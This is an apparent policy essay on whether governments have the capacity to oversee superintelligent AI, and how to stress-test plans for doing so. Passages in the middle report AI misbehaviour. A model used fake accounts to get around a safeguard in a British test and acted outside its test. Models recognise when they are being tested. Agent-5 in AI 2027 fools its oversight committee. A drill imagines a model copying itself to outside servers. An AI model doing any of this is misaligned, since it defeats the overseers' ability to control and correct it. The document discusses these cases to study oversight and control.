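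The Roman Senate faced a different danger when it appointed a dictator in an emergency, giving him full authority for up to six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis and resigned after sixteen days. The arrangement relied on the dictator having to live afterwards among people who could punish him. It broke down centuries later, when Sulla and Caesar had armies the Senate could not match and so did not need to be cleverer than the senators.

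Even a formal check may work only when it already has political support. National parliaments can make the European Commission review a proposed law if enough of them object within eight weeks. In 2012, twelve parliaments forced the first such review, over a proposed law on the right to strike, and the Commission withdrew the proposal. But the Commission could legally have gone ahead, and it said it withdrew the proposal because member governments didn't support it.

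These cases suggest that step 2 of the argument is too strong. Overseers need an independent way to tell good results from bad and enough power to act on what they find, but they don't always need comparable minds. Rost might agree, since Rost calls an asymmetry "radical" only once overseers can no longer evaluate the agent well enough for the usual mechanisms to work. A radical asymmetry therefore defeats oversight by definition, and it is still unclear which tasks would put a superintelligence beyond that point. Engineers could load-test a bridge it designed, but they would have no similar test for its advice on whether to trust a rival government.

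A related objection is that theories written for human democracies were bound to reject a superhuman official. Rost replies that the same six dimensions give mixed results for existing institutions, so they don't condemn everything. The reply is fair, but a regulator couldn't use it to identify where the usual mechanisms would stop working.

### A century of research in ten years

Overseers might eventually be able to understand a system, but not in time. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI able to do research could produce a century of technological progress within a few years. Global research effort now grows by less than 5 percent a year. They estimate that the cognitive work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the work done by humans. Once AI did about as much cognitive work as humans, it would therefore drive the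 growth of the combined total.

Faster technological change would be harder to govern because people would not think or learn any faster, and many institutions have fixed schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the last century's technological change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At ten times the speed, the thirteen-day Cuban missile crisis would have lasted about 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

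Even during Operation Warp Speed, the FDA had to announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days in advance, which may be one reason the meeting on Pfizer's vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 thinks about fifty times as fast as a person, so 15 days would give it roughly two years of thinking time. Congress could shorten a notice period quite easily, but it would have much more trouble shortening the years it takes to train an expert or negotiate a treaty.

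The acceleration would also be uneven. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the fastest progress in fields such as mathematics and computer science, where researchers can work by reasoning or simulation, and slower progress where experiments are slow or expensive. Drug regulators might therefore have more time to adapt than AI regulators. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people would find it hard to make good decisions at that speed, not that faster progress would be worse overall.

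### What could wait for a trustworthy superintelligence?

One tempting plan is to concentrate on making a superintelligence trustworthy and then ask it how to govern everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. Scientists gain little by searching manually for a drug that AI will soon find much faster. But they give reasons why other problems can't wait, which amount to three conditions for leaving a problem until later:

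- **The help arrives before the problem.** A small group might seize a country with AI that was well short of superintelligence. Any superintelligence built afterwards would probably belong to that group, so nobody else could ask it to restore the balance of power.
- **No important opportunity closes in the meantime.** The United States and China might agree now that whoever wins the race will share power, because a guaranteed 20 percent is worth more to each than a 20 percent chance of everything. Once one of them had won, it would have no reason to sign.
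- **The people making decisions can and will use the help.** Procurement or privacy rules might keep them from using the best systems, and they might ignore advice they disliked.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think most work on nanotechnology and on technology that could reshape human preferences can probably wait, because both are likely to arrive late. Work on overseeing the first superintelligence can't wait, because it doesn't meet the first condition. Officials would have to decide whether the system was trustworthy before they could rely on its advice, including its advice about its own trustworthiness. Earlier, weaker systems might help, but officials would have to judge whether those were trustworthy too.

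### Does intelligence matter without access?

A government that can't follow a system's reasoning may still be able to limit what the system can do. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, builds a model around this reply. It scores an agent from 0 to 1 on intelligence (I), meaning how well it picks ideas that turn out to work; knowledge (K), meaning the useful facts it can already reach; and control (C), meaning the actions it is able and allowed to take. Its impact on the world is then:

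**IKC + KC + C**

The first term covers what the agent achieves by discovering something new, the second by following known procedures, and the third through authority or access alone. An autocrat of ordinary ability who inherits an army and a police force has a high C. Archimedes had a very high I, but he couldn't have discovered relativity without two thousand years of other people's results. Because C appears in every term, an agent with no control has no impact, however intelligent it is.

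The formula assumes that intelligence matters less than control, so it can't be used as evidence for that claim. With full knowledge and control fixed at C, raising intelligence from 0 to 1 raises total impact from 2C to 3C. A superintelligence would therefore have at most 50 percent more impact than an agent with no intelligence but the same knowledge and access. Luuk sensibly calls the formula an accounting device rather than a calibrated law.

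Luuk also ran a simulation in which agents search for useful discoveries. Each agent faces 100 real ideas and, in the harder versions, 900 useless ones. It can test some ideas only after confirming others, much as engineers needed transistors before they could build microchips. A "regular" agent picks the best available idea 10 percent of the time and otherwise picks at random, while a "superintelligent" agent picks the best one 90 percent of the time. For both agents, a test takes one unit of time in the digital version and 100 in the physical one.

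Luuk then added chokepoints to represent safeguards such as waiting periods and approval by several people. Testing any of ten important ideas took 20 times as long as usual in the digital version and five times as long in the physical one. The table shows each agent's average time, over 100 runs, to make every gain available to it.

| Version | Regular agent | Superintelligent agent | Superintelligent agent's advantage |
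|---|---|---|---|
| **Digital, no chokepoints** | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 times |
| **Digital, with chokepoints** | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 times |
| **Physical, no chokepoints** | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times |
| **Physical, with chokepoints** | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 times |

Luuk concludes that chokepoints hold back superintelligent agents disproportionately, which is true in relative terms. In the digital version, chokepoints made the superintelligent agent take 4.9 times as long and the regular agent only 1.6 times as long, because the superintelligent agent had wasted so little time without them. But they added more time for the regular agent, about 56 units compared with 41 for the superintelligent agent. The superintelligent agent also finished sooner with chokepoints than the regular agent did without them.

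The simulation doesn't support the priority in Luuk's title either. In the digital version, chokepoints made the superintelligent agent about five times slower, but reducing its intelligence to the regular level made it nearly nine times slower. Luuk acknowledges that lowering intelligence causes substantial delays in every version, but prefers to restrict control for other reasons, which are good but don't come from the simulation. In a fast takeoff, nobody could reduce a system's intelligence as quickly as it was improving itself. Less intelligent systems are also less useful, so developers would resist, and somebody else might build the more capable system anyway.

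Under Luuk's assumptions, an agent with intelligence β picks a productive idea with probability β + (1 − β)r, where r is the fraction of available ideas that are productive. The superintelligent agent has a score of 0.9 and the regular agent 0.1, so when productive ideas are very rare, the superintelligent agent is about nine times as fast. Even a perfect agent could be only ten times as fast as the regular one. If Luuk had given the regular agent a score of 0.001, the limit for a perfect agent would have been 1,000. Nobody knows what score a human scientist should get, so we can infer little from this limit about how far a real superintelligence could outpace people.

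The simulation also gives every test a fixed duration, which Luuk calls its strongest structural assumption. A real superintelligence might invent instruments that made later tests much faster. No agent in the simulation can get around a chokepoint, but real systems have already tried, as Claude Mythos 5 did with its fake accounts in the British test. Luuk would counter such manipulation by requiring several independent approvals, so that fooling one person isn't enough.

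In the simulation, a chokepoint always opens after a delay, and nobody refuses. A real official would have to decide, and might understand the request far less well than the system making it. The official could still refuse without understanding it, which is an advantage of this approach. But a government that refused everything its staff couldn't follow would lose most of the benefits of a superintelligence. Luuk expects commercial pressure to weaken approval rules because they slow everything down.

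Restricting access therefore works best for a small number of dangerous physical actions, such as releasing a weapon, which could require two people with separate keys. Luuk acknowledges that it is weakest where everything happens digitally, as with financial transfers at machine speed. Much AI research is digital too, so a takeoff could happen largely where restricting access is least effective. But a takeoff would still need data centres, which people can turn off if they act before the system has spread elsewhere.

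### Can governments use AI to govern AI?

If officials are too slow and know too little, AI might supply speed and expertise. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) expect many civil servants to eventually supervise fleets of AI agents. One agent might review licensing rules while another checks case law and a third requests missing data, leaving an official to approve or reject the result. AI could also make monitoring much cheaper and let rules adapt as circumstances change. A regulator could then monitor AI companies continuously instead of waiting for a report every few months.

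MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest using AI forecasters, AI policy advisers and tutors for politicians, and systems that check arguments as people make them. One obstacle they describe is that, in 2025, officials in sensitive British and American jobs couldn't easily use the best models available to the public. Another is that leaders tend to choose human advisers partly for their loyalty and ideology, and might prefer an AI adviser that flattered them.

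Better information does not always make an institution better at enforcing its rules. Bullock and colleagues mention a tax department that used an AI model to find fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that some of the firms the model flagged didn't exist, but the department was slow and inconsistent in acting against them because it had no clear process for doing so.

The bigger problem is that the regulator has to trust its own AI. A system as capable as the one it is checking would be just as hard for people to check, while a less capable one might miss things. Rost notes that weaker supervisors can partly oversee stronger models, so one possible compromise is for people to check a modest system, use it to check a slightly better one, and continue from there. This would divide one large gap into many small ones, but an early mistake could affect every later step. In *AI 2027*, weaker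 models raise suspicions about Agent-4, but in the race ending Agent-5 fools the oversight committee.

Using several AI checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. If each misses 10 percent of dangerous actions, three checkers whose mistakes are independent together miss only 0.1 percent, but three versions of one model with the same blind spot could still miss 10 percent. Bullock and colleagues warn that a model shared by many agencies could make the same harmful decision throughout government. Since only a few companies build the best models, a regulator might have to check a company's AI with that company's own product or a competitor's.

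A regulator could test its AI checkers by planting violations for them to find. But British evaluators have found that models increasingly recognise tests, and a checker might be more careful when it suspected one. AI help therefore seems most dependable while systems are still simple enough for people to check the answers. A government that used this period to find out which checkers worked would be better placed later, though it couldn't be sure that they would keep working.

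### Despotic or powerless?

Even trustworthy AI could damage a free society by making its government too strong. Bullock and colleagues borrow the term "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives only while state and society are roughly balanced. A state that is too powerful becomes a "despotic Leviathan", and one too weak to keep order or protect rights is an "absent Leviathan". Countries have to keep adjusting to stay in the corridor, and a new technology can push them out.

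AGI could push a country towards despotism by making it easy to watch everyone and enforce every rule. Many laws are bearable partly because nobody enforces them perfectly. Human drivers, for example, often roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions and mostly get away with it. A version of Tesla's self-driving software learned the habit from them, and in 2022 American regulators had Tesla recall that version. Replacing officials with controllable AI agents could also leave very few people making the decisions. Bullock and colleagues consider this concentration of control perhaps the most important danger of its kind.

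AI could leave the state powerless if companies, criminals and ordinary people adopted it faster than government agencies did. They could use it to build financial structures too complicated to investigate, or to create false identities. Billions of AI agents might do more than any regulator could track. People might then stop relying on a government that could no longer protect them or understand what was going on.

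A country could face both of these dangers, which Bullock and colleagues present as opposites. Its government might monitor citizens closely while depending on a few AI companies that it couldn't control. A police force that can identify every protester may still be unable to tell whether a model is deceiving its developer. This combination may be the worst possibility for governing superintelligence, because voters would have less power to correct the government, which would still have little power over the companies.

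### Why AI may not replace bureaucracy

Bullock and colleagues imagine that a single enormous AGI system might one day do all of an agency's work. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi reject this idea in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026). They think the idea treats a bureaucracy as if it only carried out orders from the top, with some of their content lost at each level. Drawing on the political scientist Herbert Simon, they argue that officials at every level also have to interpret and revise the goals, often by adjusting to what other officials are doing.

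Sometimes those goals conflict. During the Depression, the American Work Projects Administration had to choose between helping unemployed people immediately and stimulating the economy. A computer can find the best policy once somebody has decided how much each goal matters, but that decision can't be calculated. The same is true of AI safety. Suppose a new model would greatly speed up cancer research but had a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. A superintelligence might estimate that chance very accurately, but the estimate wouldn't settle how much risk people should accept, or who should decide.

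Farrell and Shalizi also argue that AI models handle unusual cases badly. Developers train them to perform well on average, which means accepting worse results in rare cases, and a model may give no sign that a case is unusual. An official can reconsider a rule's purpose when a strange case comes up, but an algorithm may apply the rule anyway. A model that summarises thousands of public comments will probably find the common complaints but might miss the one that describes a new problem. Officials would also learn to manipulate the models. Provincial officials in China already distort the statistics that their superiors use to judge them, and could also tailor documents to get favourable results from an AI.

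The argument about conflicting goals is stronger than the one about unusual cases, because it doesn't depend on how capable AI becomes. If AGI can do the full range of human cognitive work, it can presumably handle an unusual case as well as an official can, so Farrell and Shalizi are in effect predicting that current methods won't produce AGI. They cite evidence that language models become less coherent the longer they reason, but models can already rewrite very large programs. Bullock and colleagues have the opposite weakness. They say that AGI may outperform officials "by definition", but a government can't learn what a real system will be able to do from a definition of AGI.

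Farrell and Shalizi expect AI to be very good at translating between the jargons of different military services and at bringing together information scattered across many government offices. They worry more about leaders who dismiss staff because they expect AI to do the work. One of the two asked somebody close to DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting project, whether firing so many experts would harm national security. The person replied that AGI would arrive in 2026 and make most of the jobs unnecessary anyway. A government that acts on such a forecast loses its experts immediately, even if the forecast turns out to be wrong.

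In an earlier paper, *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues argued that people should think of large models as a technology for using information that other people have accumulated, rather than primarily as intelligent agents. If so, governments would mainly have to oversee the people and companies that use AI, which is a more familiar job. But Claude Mythos 5 acted outside its test without anyone asking it to. Someone would have to stop a system that did this on a larger scale, whether or not it should be called an agent.

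Even if AI monitors become very good, the first sign that a superintelligence was escaping control might be unlike anything in their training data. An official who thought something looked wrong but couldn't yet explain why would need the authority to pause the system while others investigated.

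## How can assumptions about state capacity be tested?

Before a dangerous AI system appears, a government can run a stress test to find out whether an official could actually pause one. A stress test is a deliberate attempt to find the conditions under which a plan fails. Some need only a written plan and a few critical readers. Others test the agencies themselves, which costs more and may cause embarrassment.

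### What happens next?

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes a test for policy proposals. The proposal's author tries to write a detailed, plausible story in which the proposal makes the world better. While writing, the author keeps asking what happens next and whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. An author who can't write such a story has good reason to doubt the proposal, but writing one is only the first step in making the case for it.

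The project lists six weaknesses that this exercise can expose. The last column applies each of them to a claim about governments.

| Weakness | The project's example | The same weakness in a claim about governments |
|---|---|---|
| **Applause lights** | "Democratic, multinational" AGI, with no details | "Strong oversight" by an agency nobody names |
| **Bad analogies** | Retraining workers, when AGI could do the new jobs too | A drug regulator as the model, when staff may not understand the product |
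| **Unexamined consequences** | Beating China to AGI, with no plan for using the lead | Nationalising a laboratory, with no plan for who runs it |
| **Unfollowed incentives** | A treaty that no member tries to escape | A company that volunteers evidence against its own product |
| **Inconsistencies** | A pause that needs technology nobody has built | Inspectors who start work the month Congress funds them |
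| **Missing what's important** | Liability law, when a company must choose between safety and its lead | A 15-day reporting rule for a system that could spread in hours |

The inconsistency in the fifth row came from the project's work on *AI 2040*. The writers wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before AI became a superhuman programmer, then noticed that a robust agreement would need verification technology, much of which did not exist. They added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" earlier in the story, and this also changed what they wanted governments to do now. But the change added an assumption about state capacity, that a government could run a successful crash programme before the deal.

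The project admits that the method has drawbacks. Readers may argue over details that don't matter, since a story can't easily show which parts are likely or essential to the argument. Busy officials may prefer a page of principles. Writing a detailed story can also make the writer overconfident, because people tend to judge easily imagined events as more likely. The writer may also become too attached to one future. The project suggests using outside reviewers and writing several scenarios with different starting points.

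Overconfidence seems the most serious of these drawbacks when the subject is state capacity. A writer can invent an inspectorate in one sentence, and after reading ten pages about its work, a reader may forget that it doesn't exist and would still have to be staffed.

### Can a scenario simply stipulate competence?

A reader commenting at Astral Codex Ten called *AI 2040* "a work of fantasy" because it presumes that the United States makes only good decisions. Another reader, replying to the AI Futures Project, argued more generally that every scenario makes unstated assumptions about who may decide, who can overrule whom, and which actors comply voluntarily. If nobody has the authority to pause, verify or enforce during a race, the reader argued, the scenario is fiction and not a stress test.

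The equilibrium question only partly answers this. A third reader doubted that it works at all for leaders like Trump, who may act on ego or whim. The project replied that it doesn't think the world is in equilibrium, but that a plan should lose marks if it works only when a major actor behaves very differently from what its incentives suggest. The author could still defend the plan by arguing that the actor probably will behave that way. This is a sensible reply about what governments want to do, but it doesn't cover what they are able to do, since a customs service may have every incentive to find smuggled chips and still miss them.

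Assuming a competent government is a legitimate way to rule out plans, because a plan that fails even with a wise and capable government can be rejected without studying real ones. If a plan succeeds under that assumption, this shows only that it could work if the assumption were true, and people easily drop that condition when they quote the results. For example, one estimate is that under *AI 2040*'s policies, a Chinese effort to divert chips, starting a year before the deal, could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. This estimate, which a reader quotes in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, applies "under competent US execution". The range doesn't account for a less competent government, which might miss much more.

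Two additions would make scenario scrutiny a better test of state capacity. For each government action, the writer could name the office responsible, its legal power, its staff, and the closest thing it has done before. The writer could then rewrite the scenario with the same AI systems but a less competent government, perhaps one that acts six months late or loses its first court case. *Additional research for Plan A* calls for scenarios that change one important feature of the plan, and the competence of the American government would be a good choice.

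### Finding the assumptions that matter

RAND developed a more systematic method for the US Army at the end of the Cold War, when the Army's plans depended on a world that was disappearing. It starts from an existing plan and looks for what the plan takes for granted. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, set out five steps:

1. **Find the load-bearing assumptions,** which the researchers originally called "important".
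2. **Find the vulnerable ones.** An assumption is vulnerable if some plausible event could make it false within the period the plan covers.
3. **Choose signposts.** A signpost is an event or threshold that clearly shows an assumption becoming weaker or stronger.
4. **Choose shaping actions,** which try to make the assumption come true, or occasionally to make it fail.
5. **Choose hedging actions,** which prepare for its failure.

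Dewar's later book, *Assumption-Based Planning*, uses the example of a dinner date on Friday to explain the difference between the last two steps. Someone with an unreliable car can have it repaired, which is a shaping action, or ask a neighbour today whether her car would be free on Friday, which is a hedge. People usually find hedges harder to think of because they have to imagine that the plan has already gone wrong.

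Unwritten assumptions are often the most useful to find. Dewar and colleagues identified 23 assumptions in the Army's plan, 15 explicit and eight implicit. Of the nine they published as examples, they thought only the implicit ones were arguably important. One of these was that American long-range weapons would be effective. They found the implicit assumptions by taking each action the Army planned and asking what would have to be true for it to make sense.

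This technique works well on plans for AI. A plan for an agency to review every frontier model before release depends on three assumptions, whether or not they appear in it. The agency must have enough reviewers, the companies must hand over the real model, and each review must finish before a competitor's release makes it irrelevant.

### Plan A, assumption by assumption

The AI Futures Project describes *AI 2040* as a way to stress-test its own recommendations, so Plan A, its proposed deal between the United States and China, is a fair subject for testing. The test here covers the period from now to the end of 2030. The length of the period matters because every assumption becomes vulnerable over a long enough time.

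The first two steps eliminate many of the plan's assumptions. The scenario's very fast economic growth isn't load-bearing, since slower growth would leave most of the deal unchanged and might ease the pressure to abandon it. The assumption that only a few factories can make the best chips is load-bearing but fairly safe until 2030, because a new factory takes years to build. At least six assumptions are both load-bearing and vulnerable.

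| Assumption | How it could fail | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Washington seeks a deal in time** | Leaders fear China more than AI | No talks about binding limits by mid-2028 | Brief both parties' candidates | Regulate American companies first |
| **Companies stop training when ordered** | A court suspends the order | No law clearly allows a halt by the end of 2028 | Pass one and invite an early court challenge | Get companies to agree to a halt by contract |
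| **Inspectors find nearly all the chips** | Smuggling and missing records | A trial count misses chips hidden on purpose | Register chip sales now | Keep training paused until the count improves |
| **Monitoring devices work** | Engineers find a way around them | No design survives a year of expert attacks by 2028 | Fund several designs | Allow no training and rely on cameras |
| **Officials act on evidence of cheating** | Leaders explain it away to save the deal | Officials excuse violations of a smaller agreement | Agree on responses beforehand | Let independent bodies publish the evidence |
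| **The deal outlasts the people who signed it** | A new government, or a hostile Congress, withdraws | Support falls largely along party lines | Negotiate with both parties involved | Fund safety research that doesn't need the deal |

The AI Futures Project makes the first assumption explicit by crediting the delay to decisive action by both governments. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a more favourable review, argues that the case against a deal seems no stronger than the case against nuclear limits in the late 1940s. It adds that the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, "wasn't hopelessly far from working". But that plan failed, which is enough to make the assumption vulnerable. Friedman argues that a new deal could also fail, because Beijing might see any deal that kept a decisive American lead as a form of containment.

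The fifth assumption is easier to miss because it falls between verifying and deciding. *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, a critical essay, points out that no treaty clause can force a regulator to report an uncomfortable finding. Better cameras would not help if an official chose not to look at the pictures.

To find hedges, Dewar and colleagues recommend imagining a world in which an assumption has failed. Suppose the president signs the deal in March 2029 and orders a halt to training. One company sues, and a judge suspends the order for that company for six weeks. Officials in Beijing learn of this from the news and have to decide whether the American courts are independent or the White House is using them to cheat. If they let one Chinese company resume training as a precaution, every other American company will ask to be released too. The deal could collapse within two months even though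 neither government intended to break it.

That story suggests a hedge that isn't in the table. The agreement could say that a court delay is not a violation, provided the government appeals within a week and inspectors can watch the company's machines in the meantime. Lawyers could draft this clause cheaply in 2027.

The method depends on planners being honest, which is difficult when the plan belongs to their own organisation. Dewar and colleagues call some assumptions "suppressed", such as the Army's assumption that there would still be a separate Army in 15 years. An official at CAISSI, the American testing centre, might be equally reluctant to write that the centre may not exist in 2029. Signposts can also mislead, because a rival may stage good behaviour and an agency may report its own success. Most plans for superintelligence are tentative and have no budget. Either trait makes the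 method work less well, because planners haven't yet made the hard choices that reveal what the plan depends on.

There is little direct evidence that assumption-based planning prevents surprises. Dewar concedes that surprises that didn't happen are hard to count, and relies instead on cases where planners were startled by their own assumptions. In late 2000, for instance, a manufacturer realised that its plans assumed the economic boom would continue, but the market fell before the company had finished thinking about the alternative.

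### Running a policy through many futures

Assumption-based planning produces a list of assumptions, but some plans fail only when several things go wrong together. Robust decision making, another method from RAND, uses computers to search for those combinations. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes a cycle in which decision-makers set out their goals, options and uncertainties, and analysts then run a model of the policy through hundreds or thousands of futures. The analysts use statistical tools to identify what the failures have in common. The decision-makers then revise the policy and repeat the cycle.

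A water agency in Southern California used the method on its 25-year plan. RAND tested the plan in 200 possible futures and counted it as failing if costs exceeded the original estimate by at least 20 percent. It failed in 120 of them. Three of the six uncertain factors explained the failures, but only in combination: much less rain, less of that rain reaching the groundwater, and a larger than expected effect of climate change on imported water. When the plan kept the same early investments but was reviewed every five years and changed if necessary, it failed in about 30 futures. The agency chose a version with some extra investment, which failed in 25.

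In a second case, RAND tested an assumption about what Congress would do after a terrorist attack. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress guaranteed insurers against very large losses from terrorism, and in 2007 it had to decide whether to renew the guarantee. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money. Both had assumed that without the guarantee, a future Congress would give uninsured property owners nothing after a major attack. RAND varied the share of uninsured losses that Congress would compensate from none to all, along with 16 other factors. Renewal saved taxpayers money under almost any assumption except the one the two agencies had made. The agencies' arithmetic may have been correct, but their estimates relied on an implausible assumption about Congress.

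A toy example with illustrative numbers shows how the method could apply to AI. Suppose a government must notice a dangerous system, decide to stop it and compel the company to obey. Each step could take one, four or 12 weeks, which gives 27 combinations. Suppose also that the government might have four, 13 or 39 weeks before it is too late to stop the system. The longest of these is roughly the nine months in *AI 2027*.

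With 39 weeks, the government succeeds in all 27 combinations, and with four weeks it succeeds in only one. With 13 weeks, it succeeds in the eight combinations in which no step takes 12 weeks. Cutting a step from four weeks to one therefore never changes the 13-week result, but cutting one from 12 weeks to four can. A government expecting about that much time should work on its slowest step, even if another would be easier to improve.

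The government fails in 45 of the 81 cases, but this doesn't mean it has a 56 percent chance of failing. The count depends on which durations the analyst chose to include, and the method doesn't estimate how likely those durations are. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes the aim as improving decisions rather than predictions.

Computers are necessary because the number of combinations grows quickly as factors are added. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, estimates that people can reason by hand about no more than around four to six uncertain factors. It describes a study of AI and European competition law that had 486 possible combinations but examined each factor separately. Examining factors separately would have missed the water plan's weakness. Another study had 14 factors and more than 15 million combinations.

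The effect of state capacity on AI oversight is harder to model than a water supply. Engineers know roughly how rain becomes groundwater, but nobody has an equation that turns a regulator's budget into the probability that it notices an AI system deceiving its developer. Analysts can still use robust decision making to find which guesses about that relationship would change a decision, though the method can't reveal a kind of failure that they left out of the model.

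### What do seven 80 percent chances add up to?

Plans sometimes use a shortcut instead of a model, multiplying the estimated chances of each step. For example, if a government has an 80 percent chance of performing each of the seven functions adequately, and the chances are independent, it has about a 21 percent chance of performing all seven adequately (0.8^7).

The table compares this with two variations. In the correlated case, there is a 75 percent chance that the government is working well, which makes each function 95 percent likely to work. There is a 25 percent chance that it is working badly, perhaps because of a political crisis, which makes each function only 35 percent likely to work. Averaged over both conditions, each function still has an 80 percent chance of working. In the weak-link case, the functions are independent again, but one of them has only a 30 percent chance of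 working.

| Case | All seven work | At least five work | Three or fewer work |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent, 80% each** | 21% | 85% | 3% |
| **Correlated, 80% each on average** | 52% | 76% | 20% |
| **Independent, one function at 30%** | 8% | 73% | 7% |

Correlation between failures more than doubles the chance of complete success, but it also makes a general collapse about six times as likely. It therefore helps a plan that needs everything to work but hurts one with many backups, because the backups fail at the same time.

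Even if the other six functions were perfect, the government would succeed completely only 30 percent of the time, because the weakest function would still fail in the remaining cases. Doubling that function's chance of success to 60 percent would double the overall chance, from about 8 to 16 percent. Raising one of the stronger functions from 80 to 90 percent would add only about one percentage point.

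Counting partial success changes the result even more, but it matters which functions work. A government that performs five of the seven functions achieves little if it cannot compel companies to act. Suppose that noticing, deciding and compelling are all essential, and that any two of the other four are enough. If each function independently has an 80 percent chance of working, the government would succeed about half the time.

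Multiplying the steps' probabilities can make a plan look worse than it is. A government that has noticed and understood a danger is more likely to decide to act, so the probabilities of later steps should be higher than they seem when each step is considered alone. Another actor may also fill in when a government function fails, as a leaker does in *AI 2027*. The number of steps is also somewhat arbitrary. Dividing the same work into ten steps, each still given 80 percent, would lower the result from 21 percent to 11 percent without any new evidence about the government.

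It can also make a plan look better than it is. The list may leave out a necessary step, and the 80 percent may describe an agency that isn't under pressure. An opponent will look for the weakest function. Some functions must also succeed year after year. Convergence Analysis notes that a 1 percent annual chance of catastrophe becomes about 63 percent over a century. By the same reasoning, a 5 percent annual chance that governance breaks down would become about 43 percent over the 11 years of Plan A.

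Knowing only that each function works 80 percent of the time, we can conclude little about how often all seven work at once. They would all work 80 percent of the time if they always failed together, but never if failures were spread out so that at least one function was always broken. The 21 percent figure is therefore a poor forecast and is best used to find out which changes in the assumptions make a difference.

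### Testing the agencies themselves

Better numbers would have to come from observing governments as they try to act. RAND's crisis exercises are a start, but they end before anyone has to carry out a decision. Some tests come closer to real conditions.

**Unannounced drills** test whether officials notice and respond. At 3 a.m. on a Sunday, an AI agency's duty officer might receive a realistic report that a model was copying itself to rented servers. The agency would fail if it took more than an hour to reach someone with the authority to call the cloud company. Other services have run similar tests. In 2015, undercover American investigators got mock weapons and explosives past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

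Such drills can cause accidents. In January 2018 a supervisor at Hawaii's emergency agency ran an unannounced missile drill, and an employee who took it for a real attack sent a warning to the whole state. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction, so the accident also tested how quickly it could correct a mistake. An AI drill would need a way to stop anyone from disconnecting a real data centre by mistake.

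**Timed emergency orders** test a government's power to compel. A government could pay a company to take part, order it without warning to idle one group of chips for an hour, and measure how long the chips took to stop after the order was signed. The government would fail the test if this took longer than the agreed deadline, or if the company couldn't say which machines the order covered. The best precedent is a real emergency on 11 September 2001, when American air traffic controllers brought down about 4,500 aircraft within about three hours of an order nobody had rehearsed. But the controllers already knew where the aircraft were and could talk to their pilots. No government has publicly reported timing an order to an AI company in this way.

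A bad result would damage some plans more than others. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, Anthropic's proposal would let the government block or reverse a deployment, whereas the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal cannot block one. A slow government order would therefore make Anthropic's plan fail but have little effect on OpenAI's. Anthropic's proposal also includes deadlines that a drill could check. The Decoder reports that companies would have six months to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. A government could find out now whether enough such evaluators exist by asking every company to name one.

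**Trial inspections** can test verification. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* finds that inspectors could start counting chips immediately, so a trial could begin at any data centre whose owner agreed. The owner would secretly move some chips beforehand, and the inspectors would fail if they didn't notice that chips were missing or if they learned trade secrets they weren't supposed to. In late 2014, the organisation preparing to enforce the nuclear test ban treaty ran a similar but much larger trial, spending five weeks in Jordan looking for evidence of an invented explosion, although the treaty had not taken effect. Nobody has publicly reported an equivalent for AI, and Amodo's pilot on a single rack of chips tests the equipment more than the inspectors.

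**Legal rehearsals** test whether a government order would survive a court challenge. Government lawyers could draft a real order to halt a training run, and a company's lawyers could attack it before a panel of retired judges. The government would fail the test if its lawyers couldn't name a law that clearly allowed the order, or if the judges would suspend the order for longer than the emergency allowed. In a related test, large American banks must file plans for their own orderly failure, and in 2016 regulators found that five of the eight biggest had plans that weren't credible. Even a good plan may go unused. Swiss authorities had prepared to wind up Credit Suisse, but when the bank failed in 2023 they used emergency law to arrange a takeover instead.

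**Forecasting questions** are the easiest test to run. Forecasters could estimate whether CAISSI will publish another model evaluation by July 2027, or whether Congress will give it $20 million that year. A plan would fail this test if it needed something to happen by a certain date and well-informed forecasters gave that a 10 percent chance. Forecasts can also be unreliable. Convergence Analysis reports that predictions in a 2019 tournament on AI progress only narrowly beat chance, and that in a later tournament on existential risks, experts and skilled forecasters debated AI for months without converging.

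Questions about governments may be easier to answer than questions about whether humanity would survive superintelligence, because there are similar past cases to count. A forecaster can check how often regulators have met their deadlines and use that rate to judge the next one. One such case is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which was due in early May 2025 and came out in July. These cases are much less useful for predicting how a government would behave in an unprecedented emergency.

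### Why do governments and companies avoid these tests?

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) explains why no organisation volunteers to prepare. Preparation burdens a few organisations heavily and benefits everyone only a little, so each of those organisations would rather another did the work. Companies also gain from keeping their commitments vague, because a firm that has promised to stop at a particular warning sign has less room to bargain with regulators and less freedom when a competitor doesn't stop.

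Mengesha proposes a public registry of response plans. An independent panel would write a library of scenarios. Laboratories, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan in a standard form, covering what would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they had set aside. Comparing the plans would help find gaps and conflicts. For instance, a cloud company might be planning to wait for an agency's order while the agency was planning to wait for the company's report. The results of drills and real incidents would be used to improve the scenarios.

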